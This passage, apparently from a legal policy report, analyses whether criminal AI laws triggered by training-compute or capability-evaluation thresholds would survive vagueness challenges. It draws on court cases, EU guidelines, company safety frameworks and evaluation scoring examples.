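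A legislature can therefore fix the constitutional problem by setting a numerical threshold and naming a test, yet leave a developer with a borderline model about as exposed as before. American judges have long accepted this. In Johnson, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1913 opinion's statement that the law is full of cases where a man's fate depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree. A case decided before Johnson, on a New Jersey gangster law, holds that nobody has to "speculate as to the meaning of penal statutes", but that rule does not cover speculation about one's own facts.

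Scalia's answer to close cases has some force here. The regulator in the invented case got six successes in twenty tries, which alone would be weak evidence that the true rate is at least 25%, because a model with a true rate of 20% would score six or more about one time in five. Sixty successes in two hundred tries would be far more convincing, since the 20% model would do that well in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. A prosecutor would need a lot of testing to win a borderline case, and might sensibly not bring one.

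But Williams is harder to apply to AI developers, because the facts at issue in that case were the defendant's own belief and intention. A man who offers illegal pictures knows what he believes about them, so he has fair notice even if the prosecutor has trouble proving his belief. An AI developer may not know whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. The Court did not have to consider a fact that is definite but hidden from the person who must obey the law. Its reasoning is general enough to cover such a fact, and a lower court would probably apply it, though a good defence lawyer would argue that this difference matters.

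### Risk in an imagined case

*Johnson* shows how a law about risk can fail. The police caught Samuel Johnson, who had a long criminal record, with guns he was not allowed to own. The normal maximum sentence was ten years in prison, but the minimum was fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". Part of the definition of that term covered any crime involving conduct that presents "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", and the government said that Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun counted.

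Under earlier decisions, judges could not look at what Johnson had done with the shotgun. They had to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The statute gave them no way to decide whether, in an ordinary attempted burglary, a homeowner chases the burglar and starts a fight or shouts from a window while the burglar runs away. It was also unclear how much risk was enough. The Court had tried four times to find a workable rule and had used a different approach nearly every time. It concluded that the two uncertainties together exceeded what due process allows, although either one might have been tolerable by itself.

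Three years later, in Sessions v. Dimaya (2018), a case about deporting a man convicted of burglary, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ruling that a similar clause was void. The Court struck down a third clause in 2019. In that case, according to publicdefenders.us' *United States v. Davis*, the government asked the judges to look at the defendant's actual conduct instead. The Court answered that this might have been a good idea for Congress to write into the statute, but Congress had not done so.

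Dozens of other American criminal statutes use phrases like "substantial risk", and almost all of them apply the phrase to something the defendant actually did on a particular occasion. The Court said that, as a general matter, it did not doubt that such laws were constitutional.

A capability trigger seems to belong with the laws that the Court spared, because a capability test examines a real model, but parts of the American bill are less secure. If prosecutors had to prove that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, a jury would need to imagine how the defendant's model might develop into a technology that nobody has built, and then decide how likely that has to be. These questions are very close to the two uncertainties in Johnson. If prosecutors only had to prove that the model had one of the six listed traits, the jury would not face these questions, and the dispute would be about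 what each trait means.

The problem of the imagined case can also arise, less obviously, from elicitation. The Court in Johnson quoted a 1914 decision that preferred legal tests dealing with "the actual, not with an imaginary condition other than the facts". A model's success rate with a listed set of tools is actual because somebody can test it, but its success rate with the best tools anyone could have built is partly imaginary because nobody has built them. A statute that defines a tier by a model's "full" or "true" capability may therefore require the jury to decide the result of an experiment that no one has carried out.

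Some judges would like to abandon the vagueness doctrine. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed in Johnson that the sentence could not stand, but he compared the doctrine to other rights that he thinks judges invented. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, takes up this criticism and adds others. Still, most justices have kept using the doctrine, and in Dimaya Justice Neil Gorsuch defended it as part of the original meaning of the Constitution.

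### The European tests

European courts start from Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment for an act that was not a crime when the person did it. In Kokkinakis v. Greece (1993), a case about a Jehovah's Witness convicted of trying to convert a neighbour, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 7 also requires the law to define every offence clearly. People must be able to learn from the wording, with the help of court decisions if necessary, which acts and omissions will make them liable. The Greek law passed this test, although the Court found that the conviction violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion.

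The Strasbourg judges were stricter with professionals in Cantoni v. France (1996). Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C and surgical spirit. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicines, and French courts had disagreed about whether some of these products were medicines. The judges still upheld his conviction. They said that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, especially people in a trade that calls for caution. They found that, with good advice, Cantoni should have realised he ran a real risk of prosecution.

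This is a demanding standard for a company. Cantoni only needed to know that a court might classify his vitamins as medicines. A developer whose model scores just below a threshold would certainly know that a court might place the model above it. However, Cantoni's lawyers could have learned most of what they needed from the statute and earlier decisions, while a developer's lawyers can't determine a model's hacking ability that way. The nearest equivalent is advice from an expert evaluator, and a court that followed the Cantoni decision might well expect a developer to get it.

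English judges apply similar principles. In R v Rimmington (2005), the House of Lords held that people must be able to know what is forbidden before they act. The case concerned two men charged with the old crime of public nuisance. One had posted hundreds of racist packages to individuals. The other had posted salt to a friend as a joke, and the envelope leaked in a sorting office and caused an anthrax scare. The Lords found the offence clear enough if judges kept to its proper limits, and decided that neither man had committed it.

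In R v Misra (2004), two doctors had failed to treat a patient's infection after knee surgery, and he died. They argued that manslaughter by gross negligence was circular, because the jury had to decide whether the negligence was bad enough to be a crime. The Court of Appeal disagreed and treated the seriousness of the negligence as a question of fact for the jury. But whether negligence is "gross" is a judgement about how badly someone behaved, and no measurement could settle it. The offence survives because judges have explained it for generations, and a new AI crime would lack that history.

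The EU's Court of Justice took much the same view in Intertanko (2008). Shipping organisations challenged a directive that required member states to punish pollution from ships caused by "serious negligence", arguing that the phrase was too uncertain. The Court replied that national legal systems already used the concept, and that it meant a patent breach of a duty of care which the person could and should have met, given their knowledge, abilities and situation. On the same reasoning, the term "gross negligence" in the Italian draft decree would probably be certain enough.

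Courts in different countries have different powers over an unclear law. American judges can refuse to enforce it. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so if the ControlAI bill became law, they could only interpret it as narrowly as its words allow or declare it incompatible with the Convention. Italy's Constitutional Court can annul a criminal offence, and once did so on a ground especially relevant to capability testing.

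### A fact that nobody can verify

Article 603 of the Italian penal code punished anyone who placed another person under their power so as to reduce them to "a total state of subjection". The crime, called *plagio*, carried a sentence of five to fifteen years. In 1968, a court in Rome sentenced the writer Aldo Braibanti to nine years for allegedly taking over the minds of two young men. The Constitutional Court annulled the offence in judgment 96 of 1981.

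Readers could understand the words of Article 603, but experts had no reliable way to separate psychological domination from ordinary persuasion, or to establish that a person's subjection was total. The Court held that Article 25 of the Italian constitution requires the legislature both to use clear language and to describe conduct that can occur in reality and that a court can rationally establish. Otherwise, judges end up convicting people based on their own impressions.

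Williams imposes no such requirement on its face. An American court could say that total subjection is either true or false, and that prosecutors who can't prove it will lose. That answer is reasonable if juries acquit when the evidence is poor, but it is less reassuring when the only evidence is a disagreement between experts whose methods no one can check.

Connally suggests that American courts would not always stop there. Oklahoma's lawyers argued that the current wage was a fact anyone could find out by investigating. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because wages varied, so there was no single current rate to find.

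The same objection applies to a statute that refers to a model's "success rate" without specifying the tools, the time or the number of tries. The developer's twenty failures and the regulator's six successes might both be accurate, because the teams measured different things. The uncertainty is about what the statute means, even though it looks factual, so a defendant could bring a vagueness claim despite Williams. The legislature can remove the problem by specifying the conditions, just as Oklahoma could have written "$3.60 a day".

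A harder case is one in which the law is specific but there is no accepted method of measuring the ability it describes. Hacking probably doesn't raise this problem, because a successful break-in to a test network shows that the model has the ability. A developer can never completely prove that a model lacks it, but the prosecution has to prove only that the model has it. Manipulation is more likely to raise the problem. The British draft lists the ability to manipulate people into harmful acts as a precursor skill, and an expert who tried to measure it would have to separate manipulation from persuasion, which is very close to what the Italian experts were unable to do. A court might be more patient with AI researchers, because they can at least run controlled experiments on a system with many volunteers and a comparison group. They could measure how often people change their behaviour after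 talking to the model, but they would still need to decide which of those changes count as manipulation.

### Vagueness claims against AI laws

The clearest recent ruling concerns deepfakes. Hawaii had made it a crime to distribute deceptive AI-generated or digitally altered media about elections "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, and intent to cause violence made the crime a felony. The satirical website The Babylon Bee sued, along with a woman who wanted to post an AI-generated image of President Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor.

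In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently blocked the state from enforcing the law (*The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, 2026). The judge relied mainly on freedom of speech but also found the law void for vagueness. Speakers had to assess the risk themselves, without clear and objective standards. Officials did not have to show actual harm, so they could enforce the law according to their own values. The state argued that the recklessness requirement narrowed the offence, but the judge said it made the central prohibition less clear.

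Both the British draft and the American bill punish recklessness, so this ruling is a warning against relying on a fault element to cure vagueness in an AI law. It is hard to extend very far, though. Taken literally, its objection to making people assess risks would apply to most crimes of recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in Johnson that it had no general doubt about risk standards applied to real conduct. Political speech also gets the strictest form of the vagueness test. And the Hawaii law referred to "the risk" but did not specify how large it had to be or how to measure it. A developer that releases a model after seeing it succeed in six of twenty tries would be disregarding much more definite information.

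AI companies have had less success so far. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, xAI argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and violated its free speech and trade secret rights. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. In his order, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that xAI was unlikely to win the vagueness claim on the existing record. He reasoned that "high-level summary" was not entirely clear, but that the law followed it with a list of required topics. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset", but he noted that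 the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

That last point could matter in a case about capability thresholds. AI companies publish frameworks and test reports that use terms like "uplift" and "critical capability". A company that has used such a term for years would struggle to persuade a judge that it has no meaning. Bernal also refused to decide whether the law covered systems licensed from other developers, because xAI had not alleged that it had any. A developer would likewise need to show that the unclear part of a threshold affected its own models.

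xAI has appealed the California ruling. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal's decision to let xAI sue before the state had tried to enforce the law should help developers whatever happens on appeal. *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (PPC Land, 2026) explains that xAI had published only a limited summary and that California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. A developer could use a similar lawsuit to learn what a threshold means before anyone faces prison, but the judge could not tell it whether its next model will cross that threshold.

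An Arkansas law made social media platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behaviour in minors. Law360's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge found this part of the law likely void for vagueness. It combines an effect that is hard to establish in advance with liability without fault, a combination that also worries AI developers. xAI has challenged Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. That order did not decide whether the law was valid.

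### Questions to ask about any trigger

These cases suggest some questions that a legislature should be able to answer before it attaches a prison sentence to a trigger:

1. What exactly is the incriminating fact, including every number, tool and test condition that could change the answer?
2. Does that fact concern the model as it exists, or how it would perform under conditions that nobody has tried?
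3. Do competent people have an accepted method for establishing the fact, and which result counts if their methods disagree?
4. Can the developer use that method before it has to comply?
5. Would two prosecutors with the same evidence agree on whether the law covers the model?
6. Is a developer guilty if it tested carefully and still got the answer wrong?

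## Training compute as the trigger

A compute threshold can still leave a developer unsure of its tier, although it seems to remove most of the doubt. The company decides how many chips to rent, and for how long, before training starts. But engineers have to estimate the total compute, and their two standard methods can put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. Legislators also have to decide which of a company's calculations count as training, and the American states have left much of that question open.

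### Two estimates of one training run

The first method starts from the design of the model. A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives a simple formula:

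training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4×10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4×10^13). The formula gives 9.6×10^25 operations, which is 4% below the state threshold of 10^26.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. The company used 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 60 days. This gives about 1.04×10^26 operations, 4% above the threshold.

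The tier therefore depends on the formula. If training a model above 10^26 without certain safeguards were a crime, the company would be guilty by the second estimate but not by the first. Engineers would normally regard an 8% gap between estimates as good agreement. With a measured utilisation of 38%, the second method would also have put the model below the threshold.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe a method for estimating training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two and let companies use any other if they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%. Companies must also document their assumptions.

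The gap may have several causes. The first formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text a model reads at once. It also assumes that every parameter processes every token, whereas many recent models send each token through only part of the network. The second formula can give an incorrect result if someone uses the wrong peak speed, because a chip may be rated twice as fast for low-precision arithmetic as for more precise arithmetic. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

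Another possible cause is recomputation. To save memory, engineers often have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The first formula excludes this repeated work, but the second may include it. The Commission lets companies leave it out, while SB 53 refers only to the "quantity of computing power" used in training.

If recomputation explains the whole gap, everyone can agree about what the chips did and still disagree about whether the legislature meant to count the repeated operations. The law's meaning is then uncertain, so the company could at least raise a vagueness argument. If the gap comes from a poor record of utilisation, the uncertainty is about fact, and the company should have kept better records.

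A cautious company can avoid the problem by leaving a margin. If its actual compute might exceed its estimate by up to 30%, it can plan a run of 7.6×10^25 operations and be confident of staying below 10^26. This gives up about a quarter of the permitted compute, which is a large sacrifice, but the company knows its size in advance. Companies can't leave a similar margin under a capability threshold, because nobody knows how to train a general model so that it reliably falls short of a particular hacking ability by a chosen amount.

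The Commission's 30% tolerance applies to the estimate and doesn't change the threshold. A company that honestly estimates 9×10^24 operations but uses 1.1×10^25 has made an acceptable estimate and has still crossed the EU threshold of 10^25. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice. A legislature that copied the tolerance into a criminal law would need to specify whether an honest estimate within the margin is a defence.

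### Which calculations count as training

In California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the compute total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is extra training for a particular purpose, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks. The definition in New York's original RAISE Act added a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions and adopted California's language, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives use the same definition.

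The Commission's guidelines are much more detailed. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and they apply it to a series of examples.

| Kind of compute | California, New York and Illinois | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
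| Generating private synthetic data (training material made by an AI) | Not mentioned | Counts, including material the developer discards |
| Generating publicly available synthetic data | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Training the stronger model used for distillation | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Training models that are later merged into one | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Need not count if they helped only by teaching the researchers something |
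| Testing the finished model | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Tolerance for errors in the estimate | None stated | 30% |

Gaps in the state laws can easily matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose a company spends 7×10^25 operations on its main run, 1.5×10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2×10^25 on generating private training text. The total is 8.5×10^25 without the generated text and 1.05×10^26 with it. A prosecutor could argue that producing training material is part of training. The company would reply that the legislature listed what to include and left out generating text. American courts sometimes resolve such doubts in a defendant's favour under the rule of lenity, but a company planning a training run can't rely on that.

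Even the Commission's list leaves some cases open to dispute. A company might abandon a training run halfway through and reuse part of the model in its next run. The first run looks like a failed experiment, but it contributed directly to the new model's capabilities. Under the general rule, the compute used to train the reused part should count.

Both sets of rules add later training to the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. If the company in the example accepts the first estimate of 9.6×10^25 and then spends 10^24 operations a month on updates, the fifth update takes the total over 10^26. The update might be routine, and the engineer who starts it might not know that it changes the model's legal status. A company subject to a criminal compute threshold would need to keep a running total for each model, possibly for years and across several teams.

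Under the state laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it "intends to use" enough compute, so it can't put off its duties until the total passes 10^26. In a criminal case, the company's budgets and chip orders would be good evidence of its intent.

A compute threshold is harder to apply when a second company modifies the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and another adds 5×10^25. The finished model has used 1.3×10^26 and seems to qualify as a frontier model in California. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so. On the most natural reading, nobody owes the duties of a frontier developer for this model.

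In Europe, the second company would normally take on the duties. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here a third is about 2.7×10^25, and the second company has used nearly twice that. If the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 for models already in the systemic-risk class. That limit is much stricter in this case, but the second company can calculate it without the first company's help.

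SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed the same problem with a fixed figure. According to *Legal Considerations*, the bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning another covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. A fixed figure is easier to apply than a share of another developer's total compute, but this rule would not have applied in this example because the original model was below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

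### Europe's lower threshold

The EU's presumption applies above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. Providers must estimate their total training compute before the main training run begins. If they expect to exceed the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures. Their duties begin when the model meets the condition, even if they are still trying to rebut the presumption.

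A model trained with less than 10^25 operations can still fall within the class, because the underlying test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission treats this as a moving standard. The compute threshold therefore gives clear warning to providers that exceed it but only partial reassurance to the rest. If a legislature attached prison sentences to the European rule as it stands, a developer that used 9×10^24 operations would still have to compare its model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models.

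The Commission faced calls to update the threshold well before it gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it. Bertuzzi (2025) had reported the previous July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but by April the Commission had not committed to changing it.

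The EU's May 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed deadlines for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. Maldonado still gives the compute figure as 10^25. In California, the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and any change to the number in SB 53 would need new legislation.

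### A compute figure with prison behind it

The closest the United States has come to using compute as a criminal trigger was an export rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had already published openly.

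Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks an export rule can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. In export cases, courts usually take "wilfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. The government can also impose civil penalties without proving fault.

That requirement would have mattered a great deal to the company with two estimates. An engineer who honestly relied on 9.6×10^25 and sent the weights to an overseas data centre would not have broken the rule wilfully, even if the true total was 1.04×10^26. An engineer who saw both figures and reported the lower one to avoid applying for a licence would have been at much greater risk of criminal liability.

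No court had to decide such a case. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The rule is still a useful precedent because it combined a number that companies could calculate with a demanding fault element. It was much narrower than the American superintelligence bill, since a company could train a model of any size and needed a licence only to send it abroad.

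### How clear a compute threshold is

A compute threshold does well under the earlier cases on fair notice. A statute that says "10^26 operations" sets a single figure, which Oklahoma's statute in Connally did not. The trigger depends on training that has already happened, so a jury doesn't have to imagine how a model would perform with tools that nobody has built. Outsiders can check how much compute was used against chip records and cloud bills, and two prosecutors with those records should usually agree on whether it crossed the threshold.

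The main weakness of the state laws is their incomplete counting rules. A court would probably still uphold them, because the test for business regulation is looser and the companies involved have technical knowledge. A company whose model had used 5×10^26 operations could hardly complain that the treatment of synthetic data was unclear, because the model would be far over the threshold either way. The doubt matters mainly for models close to the threshold, and there may be quite a few, since a company has an obvious reason to stop at 9×10^25 operations if the next 10^25 bring an audit or the risk of prison.

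A legislature could remove most of this doubt with a short set of definitions. It could prescribe one formula, list which computation counts toward the threshold, and set a rule for companies that modify other companies' models. It would need to update the list as training methods change, but a company could apply each version before spending money on a training run. The American superintelligence bill especially needs such rules, because a company that crossed its threshold of 10^25 operations would have to stop work altogether.

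### Whether it catches the right models

A clear threshold can still target the wrong cases. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but legislators accept those errors because "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely". The same reasoning supports a compute threshold if the errors stay reasonably small.

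Gaps between a rule's wording and its purpose tend to grow, partly because people adapt to the wording. The article gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that travelled along an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so they were never technically in orbit. A company that stops training at 9.9×10^25 operations does something similar. It complies with the law, but its model is practically as capable as one trained with slightly more compute.

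Technical progress is a bigger problem, because it weakens the link between compute and capability even if nobody is trying to avoid the law. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. The 10^26 figure first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. If the halving had continued at that pace, by December 2026 a company could match a 10^26 model from 2023 with less than 4×10^24 operations, well below even the European threshold. The estimate is uncertain and may not apply to every dangerous skill, but even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold miss models it was meant to cover.

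Distillation adds to the problem because a small model can gain much of a stronger model's ability with a fraction of the training compute, and the Commission doesn't count the compute that went into the stronger one. Reasoning models use much of their compute after training, when they work through each question at length before answering, and none of the thresholds count it. A company could make its model better at breaking into networks by letting it reason for longer, without increasing the compute that counts toward a threshold. As Maldonado points out, two equally capable models can end up under different rules.

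The threshold also covers models that raise no particular concern. No model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when the executive order appeared. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later ones will be ordinary by the standards of their time. Maldonado calls the cost of regulating them "a compliance tax". Under a criminal statute, people could face prison over models weaker than others already on sale.

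The Commission has already had to correct a compute figure of this kind. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's 2025 working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for the wider class of general-purpose models. The final guidelines raised it to 10^23 because some of the smaller reference models came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers, which the Commission decided were not representative. The Commission still treats the new figure as an indication, so a system that can only transcribe speech stays outside the class even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

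### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

American export controls on computers are a precedent for a compute threshold. At the start of the 1990s, officials classed a machine as a supercomputer if it reached 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters could calculate the rating from a published formula. Wilful violations of the controls were crimes, as they are now.

Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to raise its limits repeatedly. Apple joked about this in a 1999 television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to be subject to the export limits. By early 2002, exporters could send most buyers in countries such as China and Russia machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, almost a thousand times the old definition of a supercomputer. Buyers could also connect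 many permitted machines into a cluster that did the work of a forbidden one. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

Throughout this period, the MTOPS rules gave exporters good notice of exactly where the limit was, even when the limit no longer identified the computers that mattered to national security. The vagueness doctrine offers no protection against a law that is clear but outdated, and American courts rarely strike down an economic regulation because it covers the wrong things. An AI developer prosecuted under an outdated compute limit would probably have to hope for a sensible prosecutor or a lenient judge.

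The comparison is imperfect because export officials mostly faced a limit that caught too many machines, while a compute threshold for AI can both catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the harmless large models but also miss more of the dangerous small ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

California legislators tried to correct both errors in turn as they revised SB 1047. The version that the Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have caught more efficient models, but developers would have had to predict their models' performance and guess which benchmarks a court would consider common. The final version dropped that test and added a minimum training cost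 of $100 million, which would gradually have excluded large models as compute became cheaper. Developers could have calculated the cost fairly easily, but the bill would no longer have covered small models with dangerous abilities.

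## Capability evaluations as the trigger

A capability threshold would avoid the main faults of a compute threshold. It would cover a small, efficient model that can break into a hospital's network and leave out a larger one that can't. But no records show what a model can do in the way that chip records and cloud bills show how much compute it used. Evaluators have to design a test, run it and interpret the result. Competent teams can make different choices at each stage and put the same model in different tiers.

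### From a feared attack to a tier

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which describes how someone could use the model to cause serious harm. Evaluators work out what ability the scenario requires, choose tasks that call for it, and decide how to run and score them.

| Step | Example for a hacking threshold | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Criminals use the model to shut down a power company | The developer's risk staff, often with advice from outside experts |
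| Threshold in words | "Can break into a well-defended company network without human help" | The developer, or the legislature if the threshold is in a statute |
| Tasks | 100 hacking exercises, or one large simulated network | The developer's evaluators or an outside tester |
| Elicitation | Which tools the model may use, how long it may work and how many tries it gets | The team running the test |
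| Scoring rule | Full break-ins only, or partial credit for each step | The team running the test |
| Cut-off | Success on half of the exercises | The developer, if it sets one at all |
| Final judgement | Whether the results as a whole put the model over the threshold | The developer's senior managers |

Under the companies' voluntary frameworks, developers make most of these decisions themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, acknowledges that setting and judging cyber thresholds can be hard. Its members also have to weigh the benefits to defenders, because a model that helps criminals find security flaws can also help defenders find and fix them. A manager who is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold might decide based on its usefulness. Under a criminal statute, the only question would be whether the model has the capability.

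OpenAI's classification of its Astra model shows how much can depend on the final judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement gave no score or cut-off. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before.

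The date matters because a model's level determines when it needs safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a "High" model needs them before release, while a "Critical" model, one level up, also needs them during development. After its August conclusion, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. If a criminal statute had required those rules for every model with critical capabilities, people who had used Astra under the old rules a day or two earlier might already have committed a crime, since the model presumably had the same abilities then. That would be true even though the company acted almost as soon as it had test results that gave it reason to.

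### Cyber thresholds at three companies

A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Security engineers would understand this definition, but they could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

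In September, OpenAI described the same ability more loosely, as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Someone who chooses the targets and corrects the model twice a day isn't guiding each step, but is arguably intervening. A defence lawyer could rely on this difference in a criminal trial, though it hardly matters in a public announcement.

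Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on conditions outside the model as well as on the model itself. If hospitals improve their defences, expected harm falls, and the same model could drop back below the threshold. To apply the definition, a company has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and what they could have done without it.

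Anthropic relies more on argument. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but set no formal threshold for them. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that developers whose models reach a threshold make a strong case that the risks are under control. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

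Putting a number in the definition doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be reached if AI progress runs at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. No test measures how fast progress would have been without that help. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. But the company admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

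Companies can use loosely worded thresholds because the managers who apply them can also clarify them. If a legislature copied these phrases into a criminal statute, a judge would have to settle their meaning, probably in the first case that came to trial.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose a legislature avoids loose wording by prescribing 100 hacking tasks and a cut-off of 50%. A developer gives its model one try at each task, and the model succeeds on 45. That score would put the model in the lower tier, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 35% to 55%, so a model slightly above the cut-off could easily get the same score. If the developer saw the same success rate on 1,000 comparable tasks, the interval would shrink to about 42% to 48%, and the developer could be fairly confident that the model was below the cut-off.

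The number of tries can matter much more than the number of tasks. Suppose the model has a 45% chance of success on each independent try at any task. If evaluators count a task as solved when the model succeeds at least once in five tries, its expected score is about 95%, because the chance of failing all five is 0.55^5, or about 5%. If they require success on all five tries, its expected score is about 2%.

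In practice, tries are rarely independent like this. A model that always solves the same 45 of 100 tasks and never solves the others would score 45% under all three rules. Most models are probably somewhere between these extremes, so a developer can't work out a model's score under one rule from its score under another.

Each rule may suit a different threat. A criminal who can attack again after every failure needs only one success, while an intruder whose first mistake would alert the victim needs a model that works the first time. The legislature has to decide which attacker it is worried about or leave that decision to the court.

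The choice also matters for real models. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. With a 50% cut-off, the model would be in the lower tier if only complete attacks counted, and in the higher tier if evaluators gave credit for each step. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, exactly half, although no model before Mythos Preview had finished the attack.

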